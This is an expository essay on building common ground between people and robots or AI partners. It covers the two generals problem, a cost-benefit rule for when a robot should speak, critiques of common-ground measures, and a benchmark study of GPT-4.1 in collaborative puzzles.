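General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it has arrived, so General B sends the messenger back to confirm. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation has arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it. A could confirm the confirmation, but then A would need an answer to know that this message had arrived. Each delivery adds at most one more layer of knowledge, and the generals need infinitely many layers.

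No cleverer set of messages would help. If a plan could guarantee a joint attack after some number of deliveries, and never let one general attack alone, there would be a smallest number that works. Whoever sends the last of those messages would attack without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general would have to attack even if it were lost. The attack would then go ahead with one delivery fewer, which contradicts the claim that this number was the smallest. The number can't be zero either, because B would never have heard of the attack.

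*A computer scientist looks at game theory* identifies two facts that together keep the generals from attacking. If message delivery isn't guaranteed, the generals can never have common knowledge that a message has arrived. They need common knowledge that they are both attacking if each will attack only when the other is certain to attack too.

A person and a robot lifting a heavy table from opposite ends would have the same problem if they had to lift at exactly the same moment and could communicate only over a bad radio link. Being in the same room helps a great deal. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a father who tells a group of children that at least one of them has mud on their forehead. Suppose two of them do, and each can see the other's mud but not their own. Both already know that someone is muddy, but from the announcement each learns that the other knows it too. When neither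 can say at first whether they are muddy, each realises that the other must also see mud, and that it must be on their own forehead. If the father had told each child privately, they would have learned nothing useful.

If a robot says "the pot is hot" aloud to two people in the same kitchen, each is more likely to know that the other was warned than if the robot sends a separate message to each of their phones. Strictly speaking, the spoken warning still doesn't create common knowledge if one of them might not have heard it.

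### Enough for current purposes

Clark and Brennan argue that partners need only enough mutual understanding for what they are doing, not certainty. The generals' problem comes from demanding a guarantee, and it is much easier to make the risk small.

Suppose the radio link loses 5% of messages, each independently. The robot sends the time of the lift three times and then lifts regardless, while the person lifts if she receives any of the three messages. The robot lifts alone only if all three are lost, and the probability of that is $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. That may be good enough for lifting a table, but not for helping someone out of bed. Unlike the generals, the partners can also start with a small, reversible step. If the robot raises its end by a centimetre and detects no lift from the other side, it can put the table down again.

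Halpern and Moses point out that partners can attain kinds of knowledge weaker than common knowledge in many practical cases, and that these are enough for weaker kinds of coordination, such as both partners acting within a fixed time of each other. They also describe cases in which partners can safely assume that a fact is common knowledge, even though it strictly isn't, because nothing they will ever encounter could contradict the assumption.

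### When to say something

How much the partners should share depends on what they could lose. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, describe earlier research that treats grounding as a decision based on uncertainty about a user's goals and on the costs and benefits of different actions. A simple version of this approach gives a rule for when a robot should speak. Let

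- $q$ be the probability that the person doesn't know a fact,
- $h$ the probability that not knowing it leads to a loss,
- $L$ the size of that loss,
- $s$ the probability that a message reaches her, and that she understands it in time to prevent the loss, and
- $c$ the cost of the message in time and attention.

If the robot says nothing, the expected loss is $qhL$. If it speaks, the expected loss is $qhL(1-s) + c$. Speaking is better when

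$$s\,q\,h\,L > c.$$

In words, the robot should speak when the expected loss a message prevents is greater than the loss the message causes. The table applies this rule to invented cases, with $s = 0.9$.

| Fact | $q$ | $h$ | $L$ | Loss avoided | $c$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mug is hot | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40 | 3.6 | 0.2 | Speak |
| The teapot has moved | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.2 | Speak |
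| The teapot has moved, but she is pouring boiling water | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.36 | 2 | Wait |
| The cake forks are in the drawer | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.2 | Say nothing |

The hot mug shows why the rule has to include the size of the loss, which GOMA's formula leaves out. With these numbers, the threshold for $q$ is $0.2 / (0.9 \times 0.5 \times 40) \approx 0.011$, so the robot should mention the heat unless it is almost 99% sure that she knows. The rule also lets the robot handle divergences that produce no signal. When the possible loss is large, a small chance that she is wrong is enough reason to check, even if the robot has no evidence of it.

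Unimportant messages can make a person less likely to take in later ones. If trivial remarks, like the random facts in the GOMA study, reduce the chance that she takes in a warning from 0.9 to 0.6, the warning about the mug prevents an expected loss of 2.4 points instead of 3.6. This is consistent with Kulić and colleagues' caution, in *Nature Electronics*, about too much communication. Signals that take less attention can help. Bansal and colleagues mention a system that used smoothly changing colours to show its confidence that it and its user understood each other, which a person could take in without stopping work.

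The rule also assumes that the message is true. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the tea has cooled, and telling the person would save her a wait worth 1 point. If it is wrong, she burns her mouth and loses 40 points. On average, speaking changes her result by

$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 40 = -1.05,$$

so the robot should measure the temperature before it says anything.

The same rule applies to questions, except that $c$ also includes the burden of answering. A robot that asks for help whenever it is uncertain, without considering how much harm a mistake would do, will ask too often about minor matters like biscuits and too rarely about serious ones like allergies. The rule's main weakness is that the robot has to estimate every number in it. A robot that doesn't know that nuts can be dangerous will assign a small $L$ to the biscuits and keep quiet.

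### Is common ground the right thing to measure?

The rule treats common ground as a collection of facts that a partner either has or lacks. In *The Trouble with Common Ground*, a 2016 commentary on a study of programmers working in pairs, Koschmann argues that Clark's model doesn't adequately explain how meaning emerges for each person from one turn to the next. He doubts that the model is a sound basis for studying how people at work stay aware of each other, and suggests starting instead from the philosopher Alfred Schütz's model of "motive coordination".

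Suppose the person tells the robot "not too full". It stops pouring at two-thirds, and she looks at the guest and says "a bit more for him". She may not have had an exact level in mind when she first spoke, so there may have been no fact for the robot to learn. They settled what "too full" meant as the robot poured and she reacted, which a count of their shared facts before and after would not show.

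The criticism is less damaging to Clark and Brennan's account of grounding, which follows a conversation turn by turn, than to measures that compare two lists of beliefs. It also matters less for facts that don't depend on what the partners say, such as whether a door is locked, than for judgments they partly decide themselves, such as what counts as "tidy" or "too full".

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a test that records the process of working together as well as the result. Forty people each solved puzzles on a screen with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model several generations behind today's. In each pair, a helper could see a pattern of four pieces and typed instructions to a worker, who had to rebuild it from 24 similar pieces. Half the people were helpers and half were workers, with GPT-4.1 taking the other role.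 In half the pairs, the helper also saw snapshots of the worker's progress. Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more with the same pieces, which gave the partners a chance to develop shared names for the pieces.

The benchmark measures whether the finished pattern is correct, how many words and turns the partners use, and whether they come to refer to the pieces in the same way. It also sorts messages into presentations, requests for clarification, repairs and acceptances.

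Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the helper could see the worker's progress. Earlier studies of human pairs suggested that partners would ask and correct more to make up for a helper who couldn't see it. Instead, the pairs in this study made significantly fewer clarifications and repairs, and mostly accepted what the other said. In one exchange, a person asked whether a piece was in the right place. The model replied that it couldn't see her progress and went straight on to the next instruction. The model also forgot corrections, so one person had to tell it again, in the next puzzle, to rotate the same piece. Poelitz and colleagues suggest that people stopped asking because the model didn't build on their questions.

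Pairs also didn't solve more puzzles with practice, although some used fewer words. Shorter conversations usually show that people are building common ground, but here they could also mean that one partner had given up. People adopted the model's numbers for the pieces, such as "ID 10", which looks like a shared convention, but they had to remember the numbers.

These results apply to one model, typed messages and a task in which a mistake has no consequences. The benchmark also measures understanding indirectly, from what partners say and do, and includes no questions about what each thinks the other knows. The results still give designers a reason not to treat silence as agreement. Someone working with a robot in a kitchen may stop asking it questions because she understands it well, or because she has found that asking doesn't help.
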